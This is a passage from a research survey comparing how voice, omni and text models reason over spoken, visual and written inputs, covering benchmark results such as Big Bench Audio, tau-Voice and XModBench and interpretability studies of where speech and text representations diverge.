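The last row shows the agent with the best average, which wasn't the best in every domain. In clean audio, it came within three points of GPT-4.1, a text model without a reasoning phase. Most of its 34-point gap to GPT-5 therefore also exists between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which are both text models. The comparison with GPT-4.1 varied by domain. In telecom, xAI's agent beat GPT-4.1 by 24 points, but in retail, where agents have to collect names, emails and order numbers, even the best voice agent was five points behind.

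Speech causes its own problems in these calls. Ray and colleagues examined tasks that text models could complete but most voice agents couldn't, even in clean audio. Of the 43 failed conversations, they attributed 13 to the agent's logic and 10 to transcription. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out, and then couldn't verify the customer. In the retail tasks, accents alone lowered completion by an average of 10 points, although Google's agent lost only one point and xAI's lost 18. These losses are weak evidence about mathematics, because solving an AIME problem doesn't depend on hearing a surname correctly.

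### Voice models with adjustable thinking

By 2026, several companies offered voice models with a setting for how long to think. These models allow a much better test than Audio Flamingo 3 does. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, compares them on Big Bench Audio, which it released in December 2024 with *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024). The test has 1,000 spoken questions from BBH, 250 each on logical fallacies, navigation, counting objects and webs of lies. The model has to reply aloud, and another model marks the reply. Three of the four tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score at least 37.5%.

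These results come from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* as of mid-November 2026. The delay is the time until the first sound.

| Model | Less thinking: accuracy (%) | Delay (s) | More thinking: accuracy (%) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio | 68.6 | 0.63 | 90.7 | 3.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 71.3 | 0.96 | 96.6 | 2.99 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 71.8 | 1.12 | 96.6 | 1.14 |
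| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 86.8 | 0.97 | 95.8 | 1.21 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | 62.7 | 0.85 | 74.7 | 4.28 |

More thinking raised every model's score by 9 to 25 points. The first row is especially relevant because Lin and colleagues tested a voice model from the same Gemini 2.5 Flash family. Their conclusion that extra thinking time brings negligible gains doesn't hold for voice models in general.

Big Bench Audio is much easier than VERA. The August 2025 version of GPT-realtime scores 83.3% on it, while GPT-realtime scored only 6.1% on VERA's mathematics problems. The newer Big Bench Audio scores therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 74.8% on AIME.

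Live voice assistants show progress on a known weakness, spoken web-of-lies puzzles. Qwen2.5-Omni solved only 52.8% of them in Hsu and colleagues' test, little better than guessing. GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort made 34 errors across all of Big Bench Audio, which includes such puzzles. Even if all 34 errors were on web-of-lies puzzles, it would have solved 86% of them, and it had to speak its answers. The two tests use different recordings and perhaps different puzzles, but that is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

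### Reasoning in the background

Another approach is to let one process talk while another reasons. ChatGPT's voice mode has done this since July 2026, when OpenAI replaced a voice model that Willison's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes as from the GPT-4o era. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the new voice model passes difficult questions to GPT-5.5, a text model, and can keep talking with the user while it waits for the result.

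OpenAI tested GPT-Live on GPQA and BrowseComp, the sources of VERA's Science and Web tracks. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GPT-Live-1 at high reasoning effort scored 84.2% on GPQA, up from 45.3% for the old voice mode, and 75.2% on BrowseComp, up from 0.7%. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, which can call only a faster version of GPT-5.5, scored 31.6% on BrowseComp. Answer quality seems to depend heavily on which model the voice model calls.

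OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its old voice mode, not with GPT-5.5 in text, so these results don't measure the remaining gap between voice and text. For a rough comparison, GPT-5.2 scored 81.3% on typed GPQA questions in Sun and colleagues' tests. If the questions and settings were similar, ChatGPT's voice mode in July 2026 was about as good at science as GPT-5.2, OpenAI's text model from the previous December.

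Developers can choose which reasoning model GPT-Live-1 works with, as OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* explains. With a model called Astra at medium effort, GPT-Live-1 scored 90.1% on Big Bench Audio, below GPT-Realtime-2's 96.6% at high effort. But on Artificial Analysis's version of τ-Voice, GPT-Live-1 completed 74.5% of the tasks, while GPT-Realtime-2 completed 39.8%. One reason may be that on τ-Voice the voice model gets explicit instructions to hand the reasoning to Astra, as Artificial Analysis's *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes, whereas on Big Bench Audio it may answer some of the short puzzles without help. GPT-Live-1's τ-Voice score comes from a single run, and it can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 85% because the versions of the test differ.

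*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) announced a similar pair of models, which Google released in September 2026. The Extended Thinking model describes its progress while it reasons, according to Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue*. It scored 97.7% on Big Bench Audio, compared with 91.7% for the ordinary version, and completed 68.6% of the τ-Voice tasks, compared with 30.1%. Extra reasoning seems to help much more with long, multi-step tasks than with short puzzles.

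### Does talking get in the way of thinking?

If producing speech interferes with reasoning, as Lin and colleagues suggest, a model should do worse when it speaks while reasoning. Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*. Their main model writes out its reasoning as text, while a second model of only 0.5 billion parameters produces one-sentence progress remarks. The first remark acknowledges the question. If a remark ends before the reasoning does, the second model produces another, based on the latest finished paragraph of reasoning. When the reasoning is complete, the software cancels any waiting remarks and lets the current one finish.

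The main model then receives everything the user has heard, so that its answer fits with those remarks. Ao and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate as one that reasoned in silence before speaking, and users spent much less time waiting in silence. Speaking early doesn't have to lower accuracy, as long as the early words don't commit the model to an answer.

Speech is slow enough that a model can reason while its audio plays. At the average rate of VERA's recordings, ten seconds of speech contains about 29 words. A model that generates 100 tokens a second could produce 1,000 tokens in that time, leaving plenty for reasoning even after encoding the sound. *Thinking-while-speaking* (2026) trains a model to alternate between silent reasoning and speech, and rewards it for keeping each stretch of reasoning short enough to fit into the playback time. The paper reports high accuracy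 with an instant response.

Both systems assume that the user has finished asking. In a conversation where both sides can talk at any time, the model may have to respond before it has heard the whole problem. *The Silent Thought* (2026) argues that ordinary chain of thought is incompatible with this kind of conversation because it needs the full problem before it can start. The paper proposes reasoning in the model's internal vectors instead of in words. For a math problem, though, a system loses little by waiting for the end of the question.

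### How long the user waits

No system in VERA was both fast and accurate, but several now are on Big Bench Audio. Phonic 1 scores 98.9% with a delay of 0.61 seconds, and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 scores 98.5% with a delay of 0.81 seconds. StepAudio 3 Realtime has the highest score, 99.7%, but takes 8.83 seconds to begin responding.

These delays can understate the wait for an answer. Artificial Analysis measures the time until the first sound, which could be a remark such as "let me check that". According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, GPT-Realtime-2 can open with such remarks while it reasons. At its release in May 2026, the model's delay was 1.12 seconds at minimal effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort. By November, the leaderboard listed 1.14 seconds at high effort. The model may have become faster or begun to make these remarks more often. The wait after the first sound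 can be long. LiveAnswer's users heard something after 10.5 seconds but waited more than a minute for the complete reply.

The best voice models score close to the maximum on short logic puzzles and start to speak in about a second. ChatGPT's voice mode has nearly doubled its score on graduate-level science, though OpenAI has not disclosed how long it takes to respond. Neither result updates the AIME comparison, because OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Live includes no mathematics test, and the closest questions in Big Bench Audio involve only adding up steps or counting the fruit in a list.

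## Matched sights, sounds and words

Omni×R, REST and VERA all start from written questions, but *XModBench* starts from things people can see and hear, such as a barking dog or a tennis rally, and matches them with words. Researchers from the chipmaker AMD, Johns Hopkins University and the University of Rochester presented it at ICLR 2026 with results for 13 omni models released between 2023 and 2025. They left out OpenAI's models because the company's developer interface didn't accept sound and pictures in the same request.

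### One item in six arrangements

Each item has a context, which shows or describes something, and four answer options in a different modality. With text, vision and audio, there are six possible combinations of context and answer modalities. Here is the barking dog example in all six.

| Context | Options |
|---|---|
| A recording of the barking | Four written labels |
| A recording of the barking | Four pictures |
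| The words "dog barking" | Four recordings |
| The words "dog barking" | Four pictures |
| A picture of the dog | Four recordings |
| A picture of the dog | Four written labels |

XModBench has 10,220 items and six questions for each, or 61,320 questions in total. The questions fall into five families: perception, spatial reasoning, temporal reasoning, language, and outside knowledge about films, singers and musical genres. "Vision" means a still picture in some tasks and a video in others. Without the context, accuracy falls to 25.1%, about the same as guessing, so the options alone don't reveal the answer.

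Many of the perception items come from a collection of short videos in which the source of the sound is visible. The recording is the loudest two seconds of a clip, the picture is a random frame from it, and the text is the clip's category name. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite filtered out clips with unclear sounds or pictures, which may have favoured items that Gemini models recognise easily.

XModBench never uses text for both the context and the options, since matching "dog barking" to "dog barking" would be trivial. Unlike Omni×R, it therefore can't measure how much accuracy drops from a text-only question. The cleanest comparison keeps the options in text and changes the context from a picture to a recording.

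### Scores for models and people

| Accuracy (%), context → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | EchoInk-R1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision → text | 88.6 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 95.6 |
| Text → vision | 79.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 91.8 |
| Audio → text | 71.0 | 62.0 | 64.6 | 92.4 |
| Text → audio | 64.4 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 91.1 |
| Vision → audio | 60.8 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 86.4 |
| Audio → vision | 58.9 | 48.0 | 45.9 | 91.5 |
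| Average | 70.6 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 91.5 |
| Standard deviation | 11.7 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 3.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 88.6% when choosing a written label for something it saw, but only 58.9% when choosing a picture for something it heard. The standard deviation of its six scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average, is 11.7 points, almost four times the human figure of 3.0. The human scores come from ten participants per arrangement for each subtask, so some of their spread is probably sampling noise.

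A model can have a small standard deviation because it scores poorly in every arrangement. PandaGPT, a model from 2023, scores about 25% in each one, so its standard deviation is 0.5.

*XModBench* also measures the disparity between two modalities by swapping one for the other while the third stays in place. To replace text with audio, the researchers keep vision on the other side of the question:

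disparity = (vision→audio − vision→text) + (audio→vision − text→vision)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that gives (60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8) = −27.8 − 20.9 = −48.7. This is the sum of two drops, so the score falls by about 24 points on average when audio replaces text. For people, the sum is −9.5, an average drop of just under 5 points.

Replacing vision with audio gives −33.0, and replacing text with vision gives −15.7. These two always add up to the text-to-audio figure, because the terms they don't share with it cancel out. *XModBench*'s project page calls the 33 points an "average gap", but the average is half that.

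### Swapping the context and the options

Directional imbalance is the difference in accuracy when the context and the options swap modalities. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher with a visual context and written options than with the reverse, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 16.7 points higher. The text of *XModBench* describes Gemini's score as lower with the visual context and written options, but its table shows a higher score. With audio and text, both models scored 6.6 points higher when the options were written. Swapping audio and vision made little difference.

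The researchers suggest that models train on many questions about images with written answers, and on few written questions with images as answers. But the second kind also takes more work, because the model has to interpret four pictures or clips instead of one.

Gemini's scores by task fit the second explanation fairly well. In perception tasks, where the pictures are easy to recognise, it scored 97.6% in one direction and 97.1% in the other. The imbalance between directions was 12.5 points in spatial tasks, 15.2 in temporal tasks and 15.3 in language tasks. In these tasks, the wrong options can differ from the right one by a single word or a small change in position. Gemini showed a similar imbalance with speech, matching a spoken sentence to its written form 97.2% of the time but finding the right recording for a written sentence only 80.4% of the time.

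Some models may not be able to take four clips at once. VideoLLaMA 2 scored 66.8% from vision to text but between 25% and 27% in every arrangement without written options. *XModBench* attributes this to a lack of training on mixed sequences of modalities, but it could also be a technical limit. According to the benchmark's code page, a common testing tool attaches only one picture or clip to each request, so a model would receive the first and miss the rest. The team had to write special software to get around this, and another model, OmniVinci, still ran only on the arrangements with written options.

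### Counting and multiplying

The XModBench task closest to a math problem is calculation. For example, a video might show someone jumping three times, and the model must double that number. The correct answer is either the text "6 times" or a recording of six jumps. In a simpler task, the model only has to count. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores.

| Context → options | Counting (%) | Calculation (%) |
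|---|---|---|
| Audio → text | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| Vision → text | 40.6 | 71.5 |
| Text → audio | 50.0 | 27.6 |
| Text → vision | 35.9 | 30.6 |
| Audio → vision | 37.9 | 29.9 |
| Vision → audio | 34.7 | 20.7 |

Gemini got between 71% and 76% of the calculations right when the options were written, but between 21% and 31% when they were recordings or videos, close to the score expected from guessing.

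The difficulty probably comes mostly from counting the repetitions in four clips, rather than from the arithmetic, though multiplication does make those counts larger. When the context is text, the model presumably reads the number and only has to double it and find the clip with that many repetitions. It still scored only 27.6% with recordings as options.

With written options, Gemini also did better at calculation than at counting, although calculation requires a count first. The calculation items may use smaller counts, or the multiplication may rule out some options, since twice a whole number can't be odd. Comparing the two columns therefore can't show how much the extra arithmetic lowers accuracy.

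Qwen2.5-Omni scored between 25% and 29% on calculation in all six arrangements. Its scores were consistent only because it couldn't do the task in any of them.

### Is it really the same content?

A model has to recognise a barking dog in a recording, whereas the words "dog barking" already name the event. If it mistakes the bark for another sound, it will choose the wrong label even if it would reason the same way about a dog it had seen. In REST, van Sprang and colleagues could exclude the questions that a model misread. XModBench has no such filter, and its perception tasks test only recognition.

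Some of the matches are even looser. For films, the picture is a poster, the text is a plot summary and the audio is 30 seconds of a trailer. For musical genres, the picture is an album cover. In the emotion task, the silent video comes with a transcript, so the "vision" version contains written words that the audio version lacks. People's high scores suggest that each version usually contains enough information to answer the question, though the versions may not contain the same information.

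Breaking down Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with written options shows where recordings cause trouble.

| Accuracy (%) | Gemini, from audio | Gemini, from vision | People, from audio | People, from vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 62.3 | 97.6 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Spatial | 41.0 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Temporal | 76.4 | 70.6 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| Language | 84.9 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| Knowledge | 90.3 | 95.1 | 96.7 | 96.7 |

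The five task families count equally in the overall scores, so perception and spatial tasks account for 16.5 points of the 17.6-point gap between vision and audio. On temporal tasks, Gemini did better with audio than with vision.

The perception gap depends heavily on the kind of sound. Gemini identified a musical instrument 97.2% of the time from its picture but only 47.8% from its sound. The recordings can't be too unclear to recognize, because Qwen2.5-Omni, a much weaker model overall, was right 69.4% of the time on the same sounds. Gemini's gap almost disappears with spoken sentences. It chose the right transcript 97.2% of the time from speech and 99.5% from a picture of the text.

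In spatial tasks, the sound may have lost the necessary information before it reached the model. In one task, models must give the left-to-right order of several instruments in a stereo recording, and in another, they must identify where in a room a sound comes from. Qwen2.5-Omni and all four Gemini models scored between 21% and 30% on both. They scored between 57% and 84% at describing the movement of a vehicle, which gets louder as it approaches and can often be identified by its engine. Merging the stereo channels into one before the sound reached the model could explain these results, since that would remove the difference between left and right but keep the changes in loudness.

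Most of XModBench's audio gap therefore seems to come from trouble recognising and locating sounds, so the gap is weak evidence about spoken mathematics, where the speech is clear and its direction doesn't matter.

Errors in recognising sights and sounds don't explain every failure on tests that combine them. *OmniBench* tests models on questions that require a picture, a sound and text together, and most of the models tested scored below 50% even when text replaced the picture, the sound or both. The models no longer had to recognise whatever the text replaced, though the text may have left out details.

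Giving a model both the sound and the picture doesn't reliably help either. When the context included both and the options were written, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8%, compared with 88.6% from vision alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 2.6 points, but Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 5.4.

### The right word and the wrong picture

The researchers asked some models to write out their reasoning and looked for cases where a model contradicted itself. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a recording of a didgeridoo and chose the right word from written options but the wrong picture from image options. In another, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the opposite direction for a moving vehicle when the options changed from text to audio.

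The didgeridoo error can't be a simple failure to recognise the sound, unless the correct word was a lucky guess. But this is one example, and the scores suggest that such errors are only a small part of the problem. On items with similar options, such as one instrument among other instruments, Gemini named the sound 71.4% of the time and matched a name to its picture 97.9% of the time. A model that did these two steps in sequence would be right about 0.714 × 0.979 = 70% of the time. Gemini scored 65.3% at matching sounds to pictures, about five points less.

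Across all the tasks, Gemini shows no shortfall: the same calculation gives 0.710 × 0.798 = 57%, and it scored 58.9% from audio to vision. *XModBench* takes the low scores without text as a sign that models have difficulty aligning sound with vision, but two imperfect steps, from sound to word and from word to picture, would produce about the same score. The estimate is rough because it ignores lucky guesses and assumes that errors in the two steps are unrelated. People scored 91.5%, above their own estimate of 85%.

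XModBench's measures compare total scores, so they can't show how often a model gives different answers to the same item. Cho and Park counted these differences for three open models, presenting the same written options with a recording and then with a picture. They used each model's most likely option letter as its answer, without having it write out any reasoning.

| Items answered differently (%) | Knowledge (1,350 items) | Spatial (465 items) |
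|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23.1 | 64.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60.9 | 54.2 |

Random guesses would differ 75% of the time, so the spatial answers are close to unrelated. The knowledge result for Qwen2.5-Omni is more surprising, because the model averaged 83.0% from audio and 83.2% from vision on these tasks in XModBench's tests. Within those averages, it was 10.5 points better at recognising a genre from music than from an album cover, but 13 points better at recognising a film from its poster than from its trailer.

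### Can later training make a model less consistent?

EchoInk-R1 is Qwen2.5-Omni with additional reinforcement learning. Its average score is slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Omni's, but its text-to-audio disparity is wider, at −42.7 compared with −37.4. XModBench says that Qwen2.5-Omni learned from conversations that mix modalities, while EchoInk-R1's extra training focused on spoken instructions. The paper infers that a model can lose consistency if its later training doesn't mix modalities.

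About half of the increase in disparity comes from EchoInk-R1 getting better with text. It gained 1.3 points in each of the two arrangements that pair vision with text, but lost 0.6 and 2.1 points in the two that pair vision with audio. The imbalance between vision and text didn't change.

Differences this small could also come from the test setup. The paper and the code page both give scores for Qwen2.5-Omni on a 6,000-question version of XModBench, and their scores for the same arrangement differ by up to 6.5 points. That gap is more than twice the largest difference between EchoInk-R1 and Qwen2.5-Omni on the full set, though scores on a smaller test are noisier.

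Even if the difference is real, comparing the two models can't show what caused it, because EchoInk-R1's extra training changed the data, the training method and the total amount of training all at once. To isolate the effect of mixed data, researchers would have to train several copies of one model by the same method for the same length of time, some on mixed data and some not.

*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) comes closer to that kind of control, although it varies the rewards instead of the data. It examines a shortcut in which a picture influences a model's answer about a sound. It compares six kinds of reinforcement learning, each run for 1,000 training steps, from two closely matched starting points. None removed the shortcut. Four added a reward for describing the input well, as scored by another model. Three of these four increased the picture's influence, and the other, which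 had a smaller test, gave no clear result.

### Newer omni models

The newest XModBench scores are for Qwen3-Omni, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2025. *XModBench*'s code page compares it with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on the 6,000-question version of the benchmark, using the same software for both.

| Accuracy (%), context → options | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
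| Vision → text | 76.4 | 83.1 | 6.7 |
| Text → vision | 62.5 | 67.0 | 4.5 |
| Audio → text | 63.1 | 71.6 | 8.5 |
| Text → audio | 59.2 | 62.5 | 3.3 |
| Vision → audio | 50.3 | 55.6 | 5.3 |
| Audio → vision | 49.8 | 52.0 | 2.2 |

Qwen3-Omni scores higher in every arrangement but is no more consistent. The standard deviation of its scores is 11.3 points, up from 9.8, and its text-to-audio disparity is −42.5, compared with −38.8. With 1,000 questions per arrangement, the change in disparity could be due to chance. *XModBench MTEB*, an adapted version of the test, leaves out 19 of the 6,000 questions because their video files are damaged or unreadable, but these are too few to affect the results much.

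No XModBench scores appear to be available for the omni models of late 2026. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) compares its model with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on other audio and audio-visual tests.

*C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on a related ability. Its questions require combining evidence from several modalities or deciding which source to trust when they conflict. For example, a video might show what caused an event while a voice confidently names a different cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73.2% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.0%, while people scored 88.6%. Qwen3-Omni scored 44.0%, up from 27.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Mukherjee and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write the questions, which may have helped Google's models.

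## What differs inside the model

When a model solves a typed problem but fails on the spoken version, its internal vectors must differ somewhere between the input and the answer. In open models, researchers can record and compare these vectors to see where the two versions diverge. To find out whether a difference affects the answer, they have to change the vectors and see if the answer changes.

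The backbone is a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni. At each position in the input, a layer takes the vector from the previous layer and adds to it, partly using information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

### An example with two numbers

Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how these studies work. A hypothetical model answers A when the first number in its final vector is larger and B when the second is larger. It answers B to a typed question that produces the vector (3, 4), but A to the spoken version, which produces (4, 3).

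Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. To calculate it, multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. Both of these vectors have a length of 5, so their similarity is

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

Cosine similarity has a maximum of 1 and is 0 for vectors at right angles. These two vectors are very similar but lead to different answers. An image of the question might produce (0, 5), which has a similarity of only 0.80 to the typed version, yet the model still answers B.

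A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read information from vectors. A probe for this model's answer would learn to subtract the second number from the first. Another probe might learn that the sum of the numbers is higher for noisy recordings, which the model often gets wrong. The sum would then predict errors, even though the model doesn't use it to choose an answer.

An intervention shows which quantity the model uses. Adding (2, −2) to the typed question's vector gives (5, 2), and the answer switches to A. Adding (2, 2) instead gives (5, 6), and the answer stays B. In a real model, researchers look for a few such directions among thousands, and the ones they find span a subspace.

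### Image and word vectors in REST

Van Sprang and colleagues tested whether the open models that answer REST's questions more consistently also have better-matched image and word vectors. For each of 1,000 items from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they gave every model the photograph, an image of the written label, and the label as text. They prompted the models to describe the main object or repeat the text, so the right response was the same in all three forms.

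For each item, they averaged the vectors across all the image's positions and did the same for the word. They then found which of the 1,000 words had the highest cosine similarity to each image. A model's score is the share of images for which this was the right word, and guessing would score 0.1%. They calculated the score at every layer, in both directions, and kept the best layer.

Higher-scoring models also had a higher RER, the share of questions that get the same answer in every form. The written labels matched the words better than the photographs did.

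The correlation covers at most 11 models from six families, so one or two families could strongly influence it. Model size could also explain it. In the InternVL3, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the larger model always has the higher RER, and for InternVL3 it rises from 32.9% to 78.4%. A larger model may be better both at matching pictures with words and at solving problems in every form, without either ability causing the other. Van Sprang and colleagues found that RER also tends to rise with scores on MMMU, a general test of questions with pictures.

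Their abstract suggests that inconsistency arises when image and text vectors occupy distinct regions, but the matching score doesn't measure whether they do. If every image vector had the same large extra component at right angles to all the word vectors, the images would be far from the words, but each image could still be closest to its own word.

Naming an object is also a very different task from solving equations, and even consistency doesn't carry over well between tasks. InternVL3-14B has the second-highest RER of the open models on REST, but it had the lowest of six models in a smaller test with photographs, drawings and descriptions of chess positions.

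Van Sprang and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work. They propose training a model to make its vectors more similar and checking whether its RER rises. Wang and colleagues' speech training included a reward of this kind, and it didn't improve Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy.

### Speech and text, layer by layer

Hsu and colleagues also looked inside the four speech models they had tested on typed and spoken questions. A recording takes up more positions than its text, so they first matched stretches of the recording to the words in order. They then compared layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For the spoken question, CKA makes a table of how similar each position is to every other position. It makes a second table for the typed question and scores how well the two match, up to a maximum of 1. The formula is

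CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where K and L are the two tables after centering. This is cosine similarity applied to whole tables. The speech and text vectors can point in different directions and still have a CKA of 1, as long as the pattern within each set is the same.

In the early layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6, speech vectors don't resemble the vectors from any text layer, but in the middle layers they become similar to those from several. This rise in similarity was much smaller when the researchers shuffled the order of the text positions, so the method alone doesn't explain it. The rise may not depend much on the content of the question, though. In a separate check, the researchers compared recordings with the text of the wrong question. The rise was only 0.008 to 0.052 smaller than with the right question in three of four combinations of model and test, and it was slightly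 larger in the fourth.

The table compares the match in the middle layers with each model's accuracy drop on spoken questions, in points.

| Model | Match in the middle layers | Drop on SpeechMMLU | Drop on BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | clear | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | clear | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | high across most layers | about 59 | about 12 |
| Qwen2-Audio | almost none | 43.1 | 2.2 |

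LLaMA-Omni has high similarity across most layers and the largest drop in the table. Part of that drop may come from badly formatted answers. In a sample of 300 SpeechMMLU questions, the marking software couldn't read 114 of the model's answers when the questions were spoken and 16 when they were written.

Qwen2-Audio's small drop on BBH despite almost no match is weak evidence against the idea that a poor match is harmful. The model got only 42.3% of a sample of BBH problems right from text, and guessing would get about half, so it had little accuracy to lose. Its 43.1-point drop on SpeechMMLU is more informative and fits the idea.

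Hsu and colleagues also adjusted Qwen2.5-Omni's speech vectors to have the same average and spread as its text vectors. This lowered the model's BBH accuracy from 62.3% to 46.8% when done at the input, and to 61.2% when done at the last layer. So matching the vectors in this simple way doesn't make them equally useful.

A perfect match between speech and text would not always be desirable either. On a set of 2,420 questions where stress, pauses or tone can affect the answer, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text alone, though some of that advantage came from badly formatted text answers.

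### How the answer forms

To read a model's scores for possible answers before the last layer, Hsu and colleagues took the vector at the final position in each layer and applied the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into token scores. They converted the scores for the possible answers into probabilities and calculated the margin, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer.

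In this run, Qwen2.5-Omni solved 233 of the 1,000 BBH problems only from text and 107 only from speech. The margin in the last six layers averaged 0.135 higher with text for the problems solved only from text, and 0.230 higher with speech for those solved only from speech. Each problem has two possible answers, so these differences amount to about 7 and 12 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer.

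This result is partly circular because the researchers grouped the problems by whether the model got them right, so a higher margin is expected for the successful version. The margin can still be lower, because they grouped the problems using full written responses but measured the margins with a prompt that called for an immediate answer. For example, in one adjective-order problem that the model had solved only from text, the correct answer had a probability of 0.90 with speech and 0.35 with text.

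A less circular comparison uses only questions that MiniCPM-o answered correctly in both text and speech. On these questions, the model preferred the right answer less strongly when the question was spoken. Its margin, measured in raw scores, averaged 6.17 from text and 3.67 from speech on SpeechMMLU, and 3.82 and 2.07 on BBH.

So similar vectors in the middle layers don't lead to equally good answers. The differences in margin appear in the late layers but might be caused earlier, by a small error that becomes visible only when the answer forms.

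### Attention spread over a recording

Attention lets a position draw on earlier ones by giving them weights that add up to 1. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, covering 90% of the final position's weight typically takes 3.74 times as many positions for a spoken question as for a typed one. In the middle layers, it takes 2.20 times as many.

Some of this spread in attention is unavoidable, because the recording takes up more positions than the text. The spread also doesn't explain which spoken questions the model gets wrong, since attention was about equally spread out for right and wrong answers within the spoken BBH problems.

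To test whether the spread has any effect, Hsu and colleagues made the late attention to the recording more concentrated without changing its total. Their setting would turn a 60/40 split between two positions into about 66/34. They coded the two possible answers as X and Y and measured the gap between the two scores. This edit widened the gap by 0.008 to 0.033 in all four arrangements of the codes and instructions.

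This effect is causal but tiny. A change of 0.033 in the score gap changes the odds between X and Y by about 3%. The gap is also unrelated to which answer is correct, so a wider gap could make the model more confident in a mistake. The model's choices also depended heavily on which answer was labeled X and which Y. With spoken questions, it chose the same underlying answer only 60% to 74% of the time when X and Y were swapped.

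Repetition in the input could also be a problem, since many speech vectors cover the same word. When researchers tested this by typing every word twice, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 67.4% on SpeechMMLU and from 62.4% to 56.2% on BBH. Redundant input may therefore be harmful, but the model has presumably seldom seen text with doubled words, which could also explain the drop.

Hsu and colleagues say their results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the models had less training on reasoning from speech. They say testing this would require models trained on matched mixtures of data.

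### Three directions for the answer

Cho and Park intervened more directly on the vectors that carry a model's answer. They used the XModBench recordings and pictures on which they had counted differing answers. They tested three models on two families of tasks, knowledge and spatial, which gave six combinations.

They recorded the vector at the position where the model chooses its letter and trained a probe to predict that letter, whether or not it was correct. The probe calculates four scores, one per letter. Adding the same amount to all four doesn't change which is highest, so only three independent directions matter, and these form the answer subspace. In the two-number model, which has only two options, this subspace is a single direction, the difference between the numbers.

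The answer becomes readable around the middle layers. By the last layer, the letter read from the answer subspace matches the model's choice 94% to 99.7% of the time. When the options were rearranged, the letter matched the model's new choice about as often, so the subspace follows the current answer and not just a habit of picking certain letters.

Cho and Park trained a second probe to predict, from everything outside the answer subspace, whether the two versions of an item would get different answers. It was right 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and two directions were enough for nearly all of this accuracy. The same kind of probe was right only 50% to 65% of the time when it used the answer subspace instead. They conclude that the information that predicts disagreement lies mainly outside the answer subspace.

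The type of probe probably explains much of that contrast. In the two-number model, the difference between the numbers is positive for A and negative for B, so two versions disagree when their differences have opposite signs. A linear probe checks whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. It can't detect opposite signs, because the versions agree both when the two differences are both positive and when they are both negative. But reading both answers from the answer subspace and comparing them would show in nearly every case whether they matched.

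The two-directional signal outside the answer subspace is still real, but its meaning is unclear. Cho and Park note that it may partly reflect how difficult or ambiguous an item is. The probe also can't predict a disagreement in advance, because it needs the vectors from both versions.

The disagreement probe's accuracy doesn't seem to come from a fixed difference between sound and pictures. A probe can classify the input as a recording or a picture from the vector every time, so the two occupy separate regions. But removing the average difference between them changed the disagreement probe's accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. This is evidence against the simplest form of the idea that models are inconsistent because different modalities occupy separate regions.

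### Creating disagreement

Cho and Park then shifted the vectors at a point about three-quarters of the way through the backbone. In the answer subspace, they moved each vector from the region of its current letter towards that of the next letter. They measured the shifts in standard deviations, the usual spread of the vectors along the relevant directions.

Shifting vectors by 40 standard deviations within the answer subspace changed 83% to 100% of the answers. The same shift changed at most 5% along the two directions that predict disagreement, and at most 9% along two random directions. Like the sum in the two-number model, the disagreement directions help predict what will happen, but moving a vector along them barely affects the answer.

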